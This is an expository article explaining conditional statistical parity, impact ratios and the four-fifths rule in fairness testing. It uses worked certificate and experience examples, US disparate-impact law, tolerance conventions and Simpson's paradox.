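# Conditional statistical parity, the ratio test and the four-fifths rule

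## What the test compares: selection rates, groups and the impact ratio

Conditional statistical parity is a fairness criterion for procedures that grant or refuse people something, such as an interview, a loan or a university place. A procedure satisfies it when people who share an accepted qualification, such as a required certificate, succeed at the same rate whatever group they belong to. Rates are almost never exactly equal in real data, so in practice testers require only that the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one reach a set threshold. The threshold is often 80 percent, which comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for judging employers' hiring tests.

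The test's arithmetic is easy. Most of the difficulty is in choosing whom to compare with whom, because the same decisions can pass or fail depending on that choice.

### Decisions and groups

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into categories. It is usually software that a developer has fitted to past cases, but it can also be a checklist that a clerk follows. When there are only two categories, the output is a decision D, where D = 1 is the favourable answer ("invite to interview") and D = 0 is the other.

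Many classifiers compute D from a score. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, fitted a standard statistical model to a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. One applicant, whom they call Alice, wanted to borrow 1,567 Deutschmarks over twelve months to buy a television. The model gave her an 88 percent probability of a good credit score, which was above the cut-off, so her D is 1. An applicant who barely cleared the cut-off would have the same D. Parity tests use only D, so they don't measure how far above the cut-off an applicant was.

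Hiring tools have the same structure. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists the usual inputs, such as education, job experience, age, gender, marital status and address. The output is a decision, a score of how promising the application is, or both. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 70, for example, that cut-off turns the scores into decisions that a tester can count.

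The protected attribute, A, is the group membership that the test compares, such as sex or race. A tool can produce very different results for two groups even if A is not among its inputs, because other inputs are correlated with A. This is one reason to test a tool's outputs as well as its inputs. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a system that screened applicants to the medical school of St George's Hospital. For years, human screeners there had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers of English made more often. A system built on those records linked race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance, and the link persisted after non-native applicants' English had improved.

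The tester also has to choose the groups, which takes judgement. In Verma and Rubin's data, a single field records both sex and marital status, and there are no single women. They therefore compared married and divorced women with married and divorced men. Using all the men would have added single men, whom their model favoured most. US regulations require employers to keep records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups, and a tester can also combine the two to examine, for instance, Asian women.

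### Selection rate, statistical parity and impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US law against job discrimination, applies the term to hiring, promotion and any other kind of selection, including getting through to the next round (EEOC, 1978).

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guide for employers on algorithmic tools, gives a worked example. Eighty White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores, and 48 of the White applicants and 12 of the Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 48/80, or 60 percent, and 12/40, or 30 percent. Comparing raw counts would make the difference look fourfold instead of twofold, because only half as many Black applicants took the test.

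Statistical parity means equal selection rates across groups, with nothing else taken into account. In the personality-test example, it would hold if any 24 of the 40 Black applicants had advanced, since 24/40 is also 60 percent, however well those 24 could do the job. Verma and Rubin's credit model fails the criterion because the probability of a good predicted score was 0.81 for the men and 0.75 for the women. The men in the data were also more likely to have a good score in reality, but that does not affect whether statistical parity holds, and people disagree about whether it should.

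The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group, usually the group with the highest rate. It is 30/60, or 0.5, for the personality test and 0.75/0.81, or about 0.93, for the credit model. With a threshold of 0.8, the personality test fails and the credit model passes, even though neither has equal rates. The result therefore depends heavily on the tolerance. Verma and Rubin set no explicit tolerance and judged a gap of six percentage points to be a failure.

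The reference group is the one with the highest selection rate, which need not be the largest group or the one people expect to be favoured. With three or more groups, the choice of reference group can change the result. Suppose the selection rates are 60, 50 and 45 percent. The second group's ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, and the third group's is 45/60, or 0.75, so only the third falls below the four-fifths threshold. If the third group were compared with the second instead, its ratio would be 0.9 and it would pass.

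### What a disparity proves in law

Disparate impact is the US legal doctrine under which a neutral practice that burdens one group more than another can be unlawful unless it is justified, whatever the employer intended. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates it with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The challenger must first show that the height rule itself causes a disparity by excluding far more women than men. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough. The employer may then justify the rule by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", the standard in the U.S. Code. The stockroom might argue that workers have to reach the top shelves. If that succeeds, the challenger can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative, such as a step stool,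 that would meet the employer's need and that the employer refuses to adopt.

An impact ratio is used only to show a disparity. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978), agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but this does not establish that the employer broke the law. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 may still be acting lawfully if its test is really necessary for the job and no comparable test with a smaller impact is available.

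### The certificate example

Suppose an employer uses a tool to pick applicants for interview. Group A has 1,000 applicants and group B has 500. Some applicants in each group hold a certificate, and the tool is much more likely to pick them.

| | Group A picked | Group B picked | Impact ratio (B/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 300 of 600 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Without certificate | 40 of 400 (10%) | 27 of 300 (9%) | 0.90 |
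| All applicants | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 117 of 500 (23.4%) | 0.69 |

In the bottom row, group B's selection rate is 23.4 percent and group A's is 34 percent, so the impact ratio is 23.4/34, or 0.69. The tool fails the test because this ratio is below the threshold of 0.8.

A legitimate factor, L, is a feature that the tester accepts as a proper reason for different treatment. If the certificate is treated as one, the applicants fall into two strata, one for each value of L: those with the certificate and those without it. The ratio is 45/50 among certificate holders and 9/10 among the rest. Both equal 0.9, so the tool passes in both strata.

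The ratio is 0.9 both among applicants with a certificate and among those without, but it is 0.69 overall because a certificate multiplies an applicant's chance of an interview by five in either group, and 60 percent of group A have one compared with 40 percent of group B. If 300 of group B's 500 applicants had held a certificate, the tool's present rates for the group would have given them 135 interviews and the other 200 applicants 18. Group B's total would have been 153 interviews, or 30.6 percent of its applicants, and the overall ratio would also have been 0.9.

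Group B has 117 interviews. At group A's overall rate of 34 percent it would have 170, so it is 53 short. At group A's rates within each stratum it would have 130 (100 for certificate holders and 30 for the others), so it is 13 short. Group B still does a little worse in both strata, so a pass at 0.8 does not mean that the tool treats equally qualified people equally.

### Why the choice of factor decides the result

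Two auditors could agree on every figure in this table and still report opposite results. An auditor who accepts the certificate as a legitimate factor would pass the tool with a ratio of 0.9, while one who doesn't would fail it with a ratio of 0.69. More data about the tool would not settle the matter, because they disagree about whether the certificate matters for the job.

Suppose the job is wiring houses and the certificate is the licence that the law requires for it. It makes little sense to ask why unlicensed applicants got fewer interviews, and comparing only licence holders looks fair. Now suppose the certificate is for a short course in stock-keeping, and the employer teaches the same things to every new worker in the first week. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, employers should in general avoid selecting on skills that people normally learn in a brief orientation, if doing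 so has an adverse impact. For that job, the certificate looks more like how the tool produces the gap than an explanation of it.

If height is treated as the legitimate factor in the stockroom example, the test compares only applicants who are six feet or taller. The employer may well hire the men and women in that group at the same rate, for a ratio of 1. The height rule then passes, even though it is what the women are complaining about. Conditioning on a factor hides any disparity that arises through it, which is a serious mistake unless the factor is a legitimate basis for hiring.

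The same reversal appears in real data. Verma and Rubin repeated their comparison while controlling for loan amount, credit history, employment and age. The probabilities became 0.46 for men and 0.49 for women, which put women slightly ahead, though Verma and Rubin considered the gap too small to matter. They offered these four factors only as possible controls, and age is an odd choice because US employment law protects workers aged 40 or over from age discrimination. Someone who used the same controls to test a hiring tool would be excusing differences that the law may forbid.

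The U.S. Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *Wards Cove* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries. It rejected a comparison between the share of nonwhite workers in the cannery jobs and their share in the other jobs, some of them skilled. It held that the right comparison is generally with the qualified population in the relevant labour market. (Congress reversed other parts of the decision in 1991.) In the example, this would favour looking at certificate holders, but only if the certificate is what makes a person qualified, which is in dispute.

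People disagree about how good a reason the employer needs. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The Justice Department set a lower bar in a June 2026 opinion that called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. Under that opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Many certificates would meet that standard but fail Burrows's test. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the decades-old guidelines has since gone to the White House for review. However, the opinion does not change the statute, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate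 the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims can still be brought. An employer who relies on the certificate may therefore still have to defend it in court.

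## The formal definition and its tolerance parameter

The stratum-by-stratum comparison in the certificate example extends to any legitimate factor and any number of groups. For every value l of the factor L, and for every pair of groups a and b, conditional statistical parity requires that

P(D=1 | L=l, A=a) = P(D=1 | L=l, A=b).

The left side is the probability that a member of group a with L = l receives the favourable decision. In a table of past decisions, it is group a's selection rate in stratum l. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) allows L to be any feature or combination of features other than D and A, so a stratum could consist of people who hold the certificate and have at least three years' experience. A procedure fails if the groups' selection rates differ in even one stratum. But rates may differ between strata by any amount, so a tool can select certificate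 holders five times as often as other applicants and still satisfy the criterion.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) gave the criterion its present name in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. Their example, from pretrial detention, is a rule that detains equal shares of the black and the white defendants who have the same number of prior convictions. Detention is the unfavourable outcome, but the definition would be the same for release, because equal detention rates imply equal release rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues credit the idea to Kamiran and co-authors, who, according to Makhlouf and colleagues, called it "conditional discrimination-aware classification".

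Equal selection rates are a good measure of equal treatment only if the decision is worth about the same to everyone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* gives a precise version of this condition, in which equal rates within a stratum amount to equal expected benefit if acceptance has the same value for everyone, whatever their group or later outcome, and refusal has another value that is also the same for everyone. This is plausible for a job interview but less so for a loan, because a borrower who is going to default may be worse off with the money. Two groups with the same approval rate could then benefit very unequally.

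### Independence within strata

For a yes-or-no decision, the criterion is equivalent to saying that D and A are statistically independent given L. To see why, let p be the selection rate that all groups share in stratum l. Since D has only two values, the refusal rate is 1 − p in every group, so the groups have the same distribution of decisions. An average of identical rates is also p, which means that P(D=1 | L=l) = p. Therefore

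P(D=1, A=a | L=l) = P(D=1 | L=l) × P(A=a | L=l),

which is the definition of conditional independence. The argument also works backwards, provided that the stratum contains members of each group. With three possible outcomes (interview, waiting list, rejection), equal interview rates would not be enough, because the remaining applicants in one group might mostly go on the waiting list while those in the other got rejections.

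Independence is symmetric, so among people with the same L, learning someone's decision should also give no information about their group. In the example, group A makes up 75 percent of the certificate holders (600 of 800) and 76.9 percent of those the tool picked (300 of 390), so the decision gives a little information about the group.

Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, replaced the decision with any random quantity, such as a salary, an insurance premium or a score. Their "conditional parity" holds if the whole distribution of that quantity is the same in every group, given the factor. In their example, a woman at a consulting firm says it treats her worse than men in her position. By choosing that comparison, she implicitly accepts that the firm may treat people in other positions differently. They call the position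 the "discriminatory attribute", a blunter name than "legitimate factor" but a clearer description of what the tester is conceding.

The general version is useful for tools that produce scores. If the scores have the same distribution in both groups within each stratum, then so do any decisions that depend only on the score, wherever the employer puts the cut-off. But parity in decisions at one cut-off doesn't imply that the score distributions match, since equal shares of two groups may score above 70 while very different shares score above 80. A tester who sees only the decisions therefore can't tell whether parity would hold at a different cut-off.

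### Limiting cases

The criterion's requirements depend almost entirely on which factors L includes. If L includes none, everyone is in a single stratum and the criterion is the same as statistical parity.

Now let L be the true outcome, such as whether a borrower would repay. The criterion then becomes equalized odds, which requires approval rates to be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would not. Ritov and colleagues give the example of cannabis charges. If two groups use cannabis at different rates, a police force that charged all users and nobody else would violate statistical parity but satisfy equalized odds. Using the true outcome as L does not fit Corbett-Davies and colleagues' definition, which draws L from the features visible to the decision maker, who cannot see the outcome in advance. Equalized odds is also hard to test in hiring, because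 employers rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done.

Finally, let L include every input that the classifier uses. If the classifier is deterministic, people with identical inputs get identical outputs, so the selection rate in each stratum is either 0 or 100 percent for every group present, and the classifier always passes. Ritov and colleagues give the example of car insurers, who for decades charged drivers more in mostly minority neighbourhoods. In a segregated city, a postcode is a good proxy for race. But a price formula that uses the postcode satisfies conditional parity once L includes the postcode, and Ritov and colleagues call enforcing the criterion in such a case "vacuous". If the classifier uses A itself, each stratum contains only one group, so even a rule that rejects all women passes, because no stratum contains both women and men.

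Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote of a "limited set" of legitimate factors. The limit matters because a tester who can keep adding factors can get any deterministic classifier to pass. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) therefore require whoever specifies the test to choose the factors beforehand, from background knowledge.

### From equality to a ratio

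Exact equality is often out of reach. If a stratum contains seven people from one group and ten from the other, the only rates that the two groups can share are 0 and 100 percent. Testers therefore allow some shortfall. Call the higher selection rate in a stratum p_high and the lower one p_low. The shortfall is 1 − p_low/p_high, and requiring it to be at most ε gives

p_low / p_high ≥ 1 − ε = τ, in every stratum.

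With more than two groups, it is enough to compare the lowest rate with the highest, since every other pair has a ratio closer to 1. Setting ε = 0.2 gives τ = 0.8, the figure from the four-fifths rule.

This form always puts the lower rate in the numerator. If the tester decides in advance which group's rate goes there, the ratio can exceed 1, and the test also needs an upper limit. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, computes the ratio both ways and compares the smaller result with the threshold, which is equivalent to requiring the ratio to lie between τ and 1/τ. For ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.25. Both describe the same disparity even though they are not equally far from 1, because if one group's rate is 0.8 times the other's, the other's is 1.25 times the first.

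Without an upper limit, the ratio test can pass a tool that disadvantages the group whose rate is in the numerator. Yuan and Wang (2024), in *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, audited COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They counted a medium or high risk score as D = 1 and put the rate for African-American defendants in the numerator. COMPAS passed with a ratio of 1.81, above the 0.8 minimum, because African-American defendants were much more likely to get these unfavorable scores. Yuan and Wang noticed this and dropped the ratio from the rest of their analysis. They could have kept it by adding the upper limit of 1.25, since COMPAS would then have failed.

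Some versions of the test cover only one stratum. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, built a tool that tries to prove properties of decision programs mathematically. One property they describe is that the hiring rate of qualified minority applicants, divided by that of other qualified applicants, exceeds 1 − ε. Because this leaves out unqualified applicants, an employer that hired unqualified people from only one group could still pass, although it would fail conditional statistical parity.

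The ratio is also undefined (0/0) when nobody in a stratum gets the favourable decision, even though the groups' rates are equal. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) avoids the division by requiring each group's rate to be at least the threshold times the other's. A stratum with no selections then correctly passes.

### The difference form

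Many researchers apply the tolerance to the difference between the selection rates instead. Baumeister and colleagues count a system as fair if the two rates, among people who share the legitimate factor, differ by no more than ε. Yuan and Wang use the same form for conditional statistical parity.

The gap between the two groups' rates equals the higher rate multiplied by the shortfall, so the ratio form allows a gap of at most ε × p_high. Since p_high cannot exceed 1, any tool that passes the ratio form also passes the difference form with the same ε, but the reverse is not always true. The choice of form matters most when selection is rare. With ε = 0.2, a tool that picked 10 percent of one group and nobody from the other would pass the difference form, but to pass the ratio form it would have to pick at least 8 percent of the second group.

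In the certificate example, the impact ratio is 0.90 in both strata, but the gap is five percentage points among certificate holders and one point among the rest.

| ε | Threshold τ | Band for the ratio | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.25 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 1.11 | Pass, with nothing to spare | Pass |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 to 1.05 | Fail | Pass, with nothing to spare |

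At ε = 0.05, the same decisions fail the ratio form and pass the other. To pass the ratio form, the tool would have to pick seven more group B applicants for interviews, with 95 certificate holders instead of 90 and 29 other applicants instead of 27.

At ε = 0.1, the tool passes if the ratio must be "at least" 0.9, but fails under the formula that Albarghouthi and colleagues use, which requires a ratio strictly greater than 0.9. A ratio exactly at the threshold also causes trouble for software. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, wrote a program that draws simulated applicants until it has enough evidence to decide whether the ratio reaches the threshold. If the threshold and the true ratio are both exactly 0.8, the program may never stop, because no amount of sampling can settle which side of the threshold the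 ratio is on.

The gap and the ratio each have advantages. The gap gives the number of people affected per hundred, and its size stays the same if the tester counts refusals instead of selections, whereas the ratio changes. But a one-point gap is trivial when half of the applicants succeed and large when 2 percent do. Charpentier describes a compromise, which he credits to Žliobaitė, that divides the gap by the largest gap possible given the group sizes and the number of people selected. If all 390 picks among certificate holders had gone to group A, its rate would have been 65 percent against zero, so the actual gap of five points is about 8 percent of the maximum. Among the other applicants, the largest possible gap was 16.75 points, so the actual gap of one point is about 6 percent of the maximum. By this measure the strata look fairly similar, as they do in the ratio form.

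### The same tolerance under different symbols

The meaning of ε varies between papers. Albarghouthi and colleagues write the threshold as 1 − ε, as does the earlier *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016). Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021), whose paper *fairmodels* presents a software package for checking classifiers, use ε for the threshold itself, with a default of 0.8.

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, apply a limit of 1.25 to a ratio of losses, not selection rates. They test whether a model treats similar individuals similarly. Their method changes a person's record in ways that ought not to matter, looking for changes that make the model perform worse. It then divides the model's loss, a measure of its error, on the changed record by its loss on the original. A fair model should have an average ratio near 1. They set the limit at five-fourths,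 the reciprocal of the four-fifths threshold, because a high loss is bad and a high selection rate is good.

| Source | Symbol | Usual or equivalent value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albarghouthi and colleagues; Yuan and Wang | ε | 0.2 | Shortfall of the ratio from 1 |
| Bastani and colleagues | c | 0.2 | Shortfall of the ratio from 1 |
| Charpentier | d | 0.8 | Lowest ratio |
| Wiśniewski and Biecek | ε | 0.8 | Lowest ratio (the highest is 1/ε) |
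| Maity and colleagues | δ | 1.25 | Highest ratio of losses |
| Baumeister and colleagues | ε | No fixed equivalent | Largest gap between rates |

Mixing up these conventions can invalidate an audit. Someone who enters 0.2 as the tolerance in fairmodels will accept any ratio between 0.2 and 5, and setting ε = 0.8 in Yuan and Wang's formula allows one group's selection rate to be a fifth of the other's. A report that gives only "ε = 0.2" is ambiguous because the number could refer to a ratio or a gap, so it is safer to write out the full condition.

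### What could justify a value of ε

Researchers have mostly borrowed 0.8 from employment law without arguing that it suits their own problem. Yuan and Wang found "no formal guide on how to set" the tolerance, so they used 0.2. They applied it to gaps as well as ratios, although a gap of 0.2 is usually a much looser standard. Albarghouthi and colleagues used 0.1, which they described as an illustration. Wiśniewski and Biecek apply 0.8 to five measures, including accuracy, but sensibly advise users to consider whether each case needs another value. A model that was right about 95 percent of one group and 77 percent of another would pass their accuracy check, and it is hard to see why a rule about hiring rates would justify that difference.

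One of the two common arguments for allowing some tolerance is that exact equality is impractical, as Charpentier and *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) both observe. This is right, but it supports only a very small ε when the strata are large. Group B has 200 certificate holders, so its selection rate can move in steps of half a percentage point. The employer could always get within a quarter of a point of group A's 50 percent, for a ratio of at least 0.995. Rounding to whole people therefore can't explain a threshold of 0.8 in this case.

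The other argument for a tolerance above zero is that ε = 0 would sacrifice too much accuracy, which is why Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) reject it as a target in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*. This argument does not determine how large the tolerance should be. Choosing a value would require weighing the lost accuracy against the harm to the group with the lower rate.

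The harm that a tolerance allows is easy to express as a number of people. In the certificate example, group B would get 130 interviews at group A's rates. A tolerance of 0.2 lets the employer cut a fifth of these, or 26, before the tool fails the test, while a tolerance of 0.05 lets it cut six. Whether losing 26 interviews is acceptable depends on what the interviews are worth and how hard it would be to avoid losing them. Lettich and colleagues therefore treat ε as a threshold that depends on the application and on policy.

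Lettich and colleagues also separate the choice of tolerance from statistical significance. A significance test checks whether a disparity is larger than chance would easily produce, while the tolerance sets how large a real disparity may be. In a large enough sample, a ratio of 0.99 can be statistically significant and still be well within tolerance, but in a small sample a ratio of 0.5 may be compatible with chance. They therefore test first for any departure from exact parity and leave the question of whether it is too large to a later assessment. Their example tolerance of five percentage points would allow rates of 60 and 56 percent but not 60 and 52. Both pairs would pass the four-fifths rule, with ratios of 0.93 and 0.87.

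### Factors with many values

Conditioning on whether someone holds a certificate creates two strata, but conditioning on a test score, salary or loan amount can create nearly as many strata as there are people. A stratum with only one person allows no comparison between groups. Combining factors also increases the number of strata. Verma and Rubin's four controls would split their 1,000 loan applicants into 625 strata even if each control had only five categories.

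The usual remedy is binning, or grouping neighbouring values and treating each group as one stratum. Yuan and Wang took prior convictions as the legitimate factor for COMPAS and compared only defendants who had at least one. The gap between African-American and other defendants in the share with a medium or high score was 0.26 overall and 0.25 in this stratum, so conditioning made almost no difference. But the stratum includes both people with one prior conviction and people with fifteen. If the groups differ in how many convictions their members have, some of the remaining gap may come from that, and the test doesn't measure how much. Their software also defines its bins as "more than x convictions", so bins for different values of x overlap. A careful tester would want separate bins, such as one to three and four or more.

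A wide bin can create a disparity, as pooling all the applicants did in the certificate example. It can also hide one. Suppose an employer's legitimate factor is experience, and a tester puts everyone with less than ten years into one bin:

| Experience | Group A picked | Group B picked | Impact ratio (B/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 20 of 100 (20%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 0.60 |
| 5 to 9 years | 60 of 100 (60%) | 69 of 150 (46%) | 0.77 |
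| Under 10 years | 80 of 200 (40%) | 75 of 200 (37.5%) | 0.94 |

Group B does clearly worse at both levels of experience, with both ratios below 0.8. In the wide bin the ratio is 0.94, because group B has more experienced applicants, which offsets most of the worse treatment.

Geographers know a version of this as the modifiable areal unit problem, in which results change with the boundaries on the map. Lettich and colleagues illustrate it with 52 people, 54 percent of whom get a negative decision. In one small area the figure is 90 percent. When they divide the map into two halves, the half that contains this area shows only 57 percent, which hides the problem. Four vertical strips reveal it but four horizontal strips do not, so making the cells smaller is not enough if the edges fall in the wrong places.

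Very narrow bins have the opposite fault, because many will contain members of only one group and the tester has to leave out the people in them. Binning on every input brings back the case in which any deterministic classifier passes, while a single bin for everyone gives statistical parity. Choosing the bin width is therefore as much a decision about fairness as choosing L, but analysts sometimes choose it for other reasons. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) converted numeric columns into categories to keep their computations manageable. That was reasonable for exploring data but would be a poor way to decide which applicants are comparable.

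Lettich and colleagues repeat their analysis with several cell sizes and grid positions, then combine the evidence. A tester could do the same with bins of experience or test scores. Fixing the bin boundaries before looking at the decisions would also help, as Baumeister and colleagues require for the factors. An employer who draws the boundaries afterwards can merge a stratum that fails the test with a neighbouring one that passes.

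## What follows from the arithmetic of ratios

Once a tester has fixed the strata, the groups and the tolerance, the rest is arithmetic. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, credit the four-fifths rule with "arithmetic directness" but find many ambiguities in its definition and use. Some of the difficulties remain even when the tester knows the true selection rates and there is no sampling error.

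### From the strata to the whole

In the certificate example, the impact ratio is 0.9 in both strata and 0.69 overall. At group A's rates within each stratum, group B would get 130 interviews, or 26 percent of its applicants. Its actual rate is 23.4 percent and group A's is 34 percent, so

23.4/34 = (23.4/26) × (26/34) = 0.9 × 0.765 = 0.69.

One of the two factors, W (for "within strata"), reflects how the tool treats people with the same qualification. The other, C (for "composition"), reflects only that fewer members of group B have the certificate.

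The same split works for any number of strata. Let a_l and b_l be the selection rates of groups A and B in stratum l, and let u_l and v_l be the shares of group A and group B that belong to it. Then the overall ratio is W × C, where

W = Σ v_l b_l / Σ v_l a_l and C = Σ v_l a_l / Σ u_l a_l.

If every stratum passes, W is at least τ. Passing means that b_l ≥ τ a_l in every stratum, and multiplying both sides by v_l and summing over the strata gives group B's overall rate on the left and τ times the hypothetical rate on the right. (This assumes that every stratum with members of group B also has members of group A, since otherwise a_l is undefined.) The converse is false because W is an average of the stratum ratios, so a high ratio in one stratum can offset a low one in another.

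C has no such guarantee, because the test never compares one stratum with another. Suppose a tool picks half the certificate holders in each group and nobody else. Then W is 1, and C is the share of group B that holds the certificate divided by the share of group A that does. If 80 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B hold it, the overall ratio is 0.025, although the tool satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly. With a smaller share in group B, C could be as close to zero as you like.

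C has limits, but they depend on facts that the test doesn't use. It can't be lower than group A's lowest stratum rate divided by its highest, which in the certificate example is 10/50 = 0.2. It also can't be lower than the smallest value of v_l/u_l, which is 40/60 ≈ 0.67. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) has a related lemma, which bounds the overall disparity by a ratio of conditional probabilities. It also gives an invented example in which, among law students with the same bar exam result, a poorer student never gets a lower admissions score than a richer one. Yet the average score at one poverty level is 1.2 points lower than at the next richer level, because the two levels have very different pass rates.

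Equalized odds, which uses the true outcome as L, has the same property. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) shows that a classifier satisfying it will violate statistical parity if the groups' true outcomes differ and its predictions are related to those outcomes. For a lender that satisfies equalized odds, the gap in approval rates between groups equals the gap in repayment rates multiplied by the difference between the approval rates of good and bad borrowers. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another would repay, and the lender approves 90 percent of those who would and 20 percent of those who wouldn't. The overall approval rates are 62 and 48 percent, a gap of 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. Their ratio is 0.77, so the lender fails the four-fifths test even though it approves equally reliable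 borrowers at the same rate in both groups.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, state a theorem that contradicts this. They limit how far the probability of any outcome, including rejection, may differ between groups, and claim that a limit that holds in every stratum also holds overall. In the certificate example, the most unequal ratio in either stratum, counting both interviews and rejections, is 0.9, but the overall ratio is 0.69, so the theorem is false in general. The proof mistakenly divides one sum by another term by term. The theorem does hold if both groups have the same mix of strata, because C is then 1. But a university that relied on it in general would wrongly conclude that fair admissions in every department guarantee that the university as a whole passes.

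### Simpson's paradox

A tool can also pass overall and fail in a stratum. Suppose group A is unchanged, but 400 of group B's 500 applicants hold the certificate, and the tool picks 35 percent of them and 10 percent of the other 100. Then 150 of group B's applicants, or 30 percent, get interviews. The overall ratio is 0.88, but the ratio among certificate holders is 0.7.

| Group B's applicants | Ratio with certificate | Ratio without | W | C | Overall ratio |
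|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 holders at 45%, 300 others at 9% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 400 holders at 35%, 100 others at 10% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| 400 holders at 45%, 100 others at 9% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 1.11 |

In the last row, group B does worse in both strata but better overall. This is the most striking form of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that "emerges, disappears or reverses" when a population is divided into subpopulations. The arithmetic is sound, but most people find it surprising. In the middle row, group B also does worse overall, so only the verdict reverses.

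The best-known real case comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) reports that the university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, a ratio of 0.795, just short of four-fifths. But women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into, and the department-level figures, taken together, showed a small but statistically significant bias in women's favour.

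*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) treats Simpson's paradox as the theoretical basis for conditional statistical parity. The paradox explains why overall rates can mislead, but it doesn't show that the stratum rates are the right ones to use. At Berkeley, that depends on whether the choice of department is a legitimate factor.

### Explained and unexplained differences

Computer scientists usually split a disparity using differences instead of ratios. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders introduced their method in 2011 and developed it in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013). They start with the gap between the groups' overall selection rates and subtract the part that the legitimate factor explains:

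explained part = Σ (u_l − v_l) × (a_l + b_l)/2.

For each stratum, the formula multiplies the difference between the shares of each group that belong to it by the average of the two groups' selection rates there. In the certificate example, the average rates are 47.5 and 9.5 percent, and the groups' shares differ by 20 percentage points in each stratum, in opposite directions. Adding the two products gives an explained part of 0.2 × 47.5 − 0.2 × 9.5, or 7.6 points. The overall gap is 10.6 points, which leaves 3.0 unexplained.

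Žliobaitė and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented university that has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Eighty percent of the women apply to medicine and 80 percent of the men to computer science. If medicine accepts 20 percent of its applicants and computer science 40 percent, regardless of sex, the university accepts 36 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women, and programme choice explains the whole gap. If medicine instead accepts 25 percent of men and 15 percent of women, and computer science accepts 45 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the overall rates are 41 percent for men and 19 percent for women. Programme choice then explains 12 points of the 22-point gap and leaves 10 unexplained. In ratio form, W is 0.66 and C is 0.71.

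Žliobaitė and colleagues average the two groups' acceptance rates because they assume that a biased assessor adds a fixed amount to every man's score and subtracts the same amount from every woman's, so the fair rate is roughly halfway between the actual rates. They considered using each programme's overall acceptance rate instead, which would be 17 percent for medicine and 43 percent for computer science. They rejected this because most applicants to medicine are women, so the bias against women makes medicine look more selective than it is. A classifier that reproduced those overall rates would turn bias based on sex into bias based on programme.

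If the bias consisted only of a penalty for one group, the other group's rates would be the better standard. W and C use group A's rates in this way. The choice makes a modest difference in the certificate example:

| Rates used as the standard | Explained gap | Unexplained gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's | 8.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Average of both groups' | 7.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Group B's | 7.2 points | 3.4 points |

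With the averaged rates, the unexplained part is an average of the gaps in the strata, weighted by the two groups' average share in each. It therefore can't exceed ε if no stratum has a gap larger than ε, but it can be zero when the strata have large gaps in opposite directions. If the tool picked 45 percent of group B's certificate holders and 15 percent of its other applicants, group B would be five points behind in one stratum and five ahead in the other, and the unexplained part would be zero. So the split is useful for describing a disparity but can't replace the stratum-by-stratum test.

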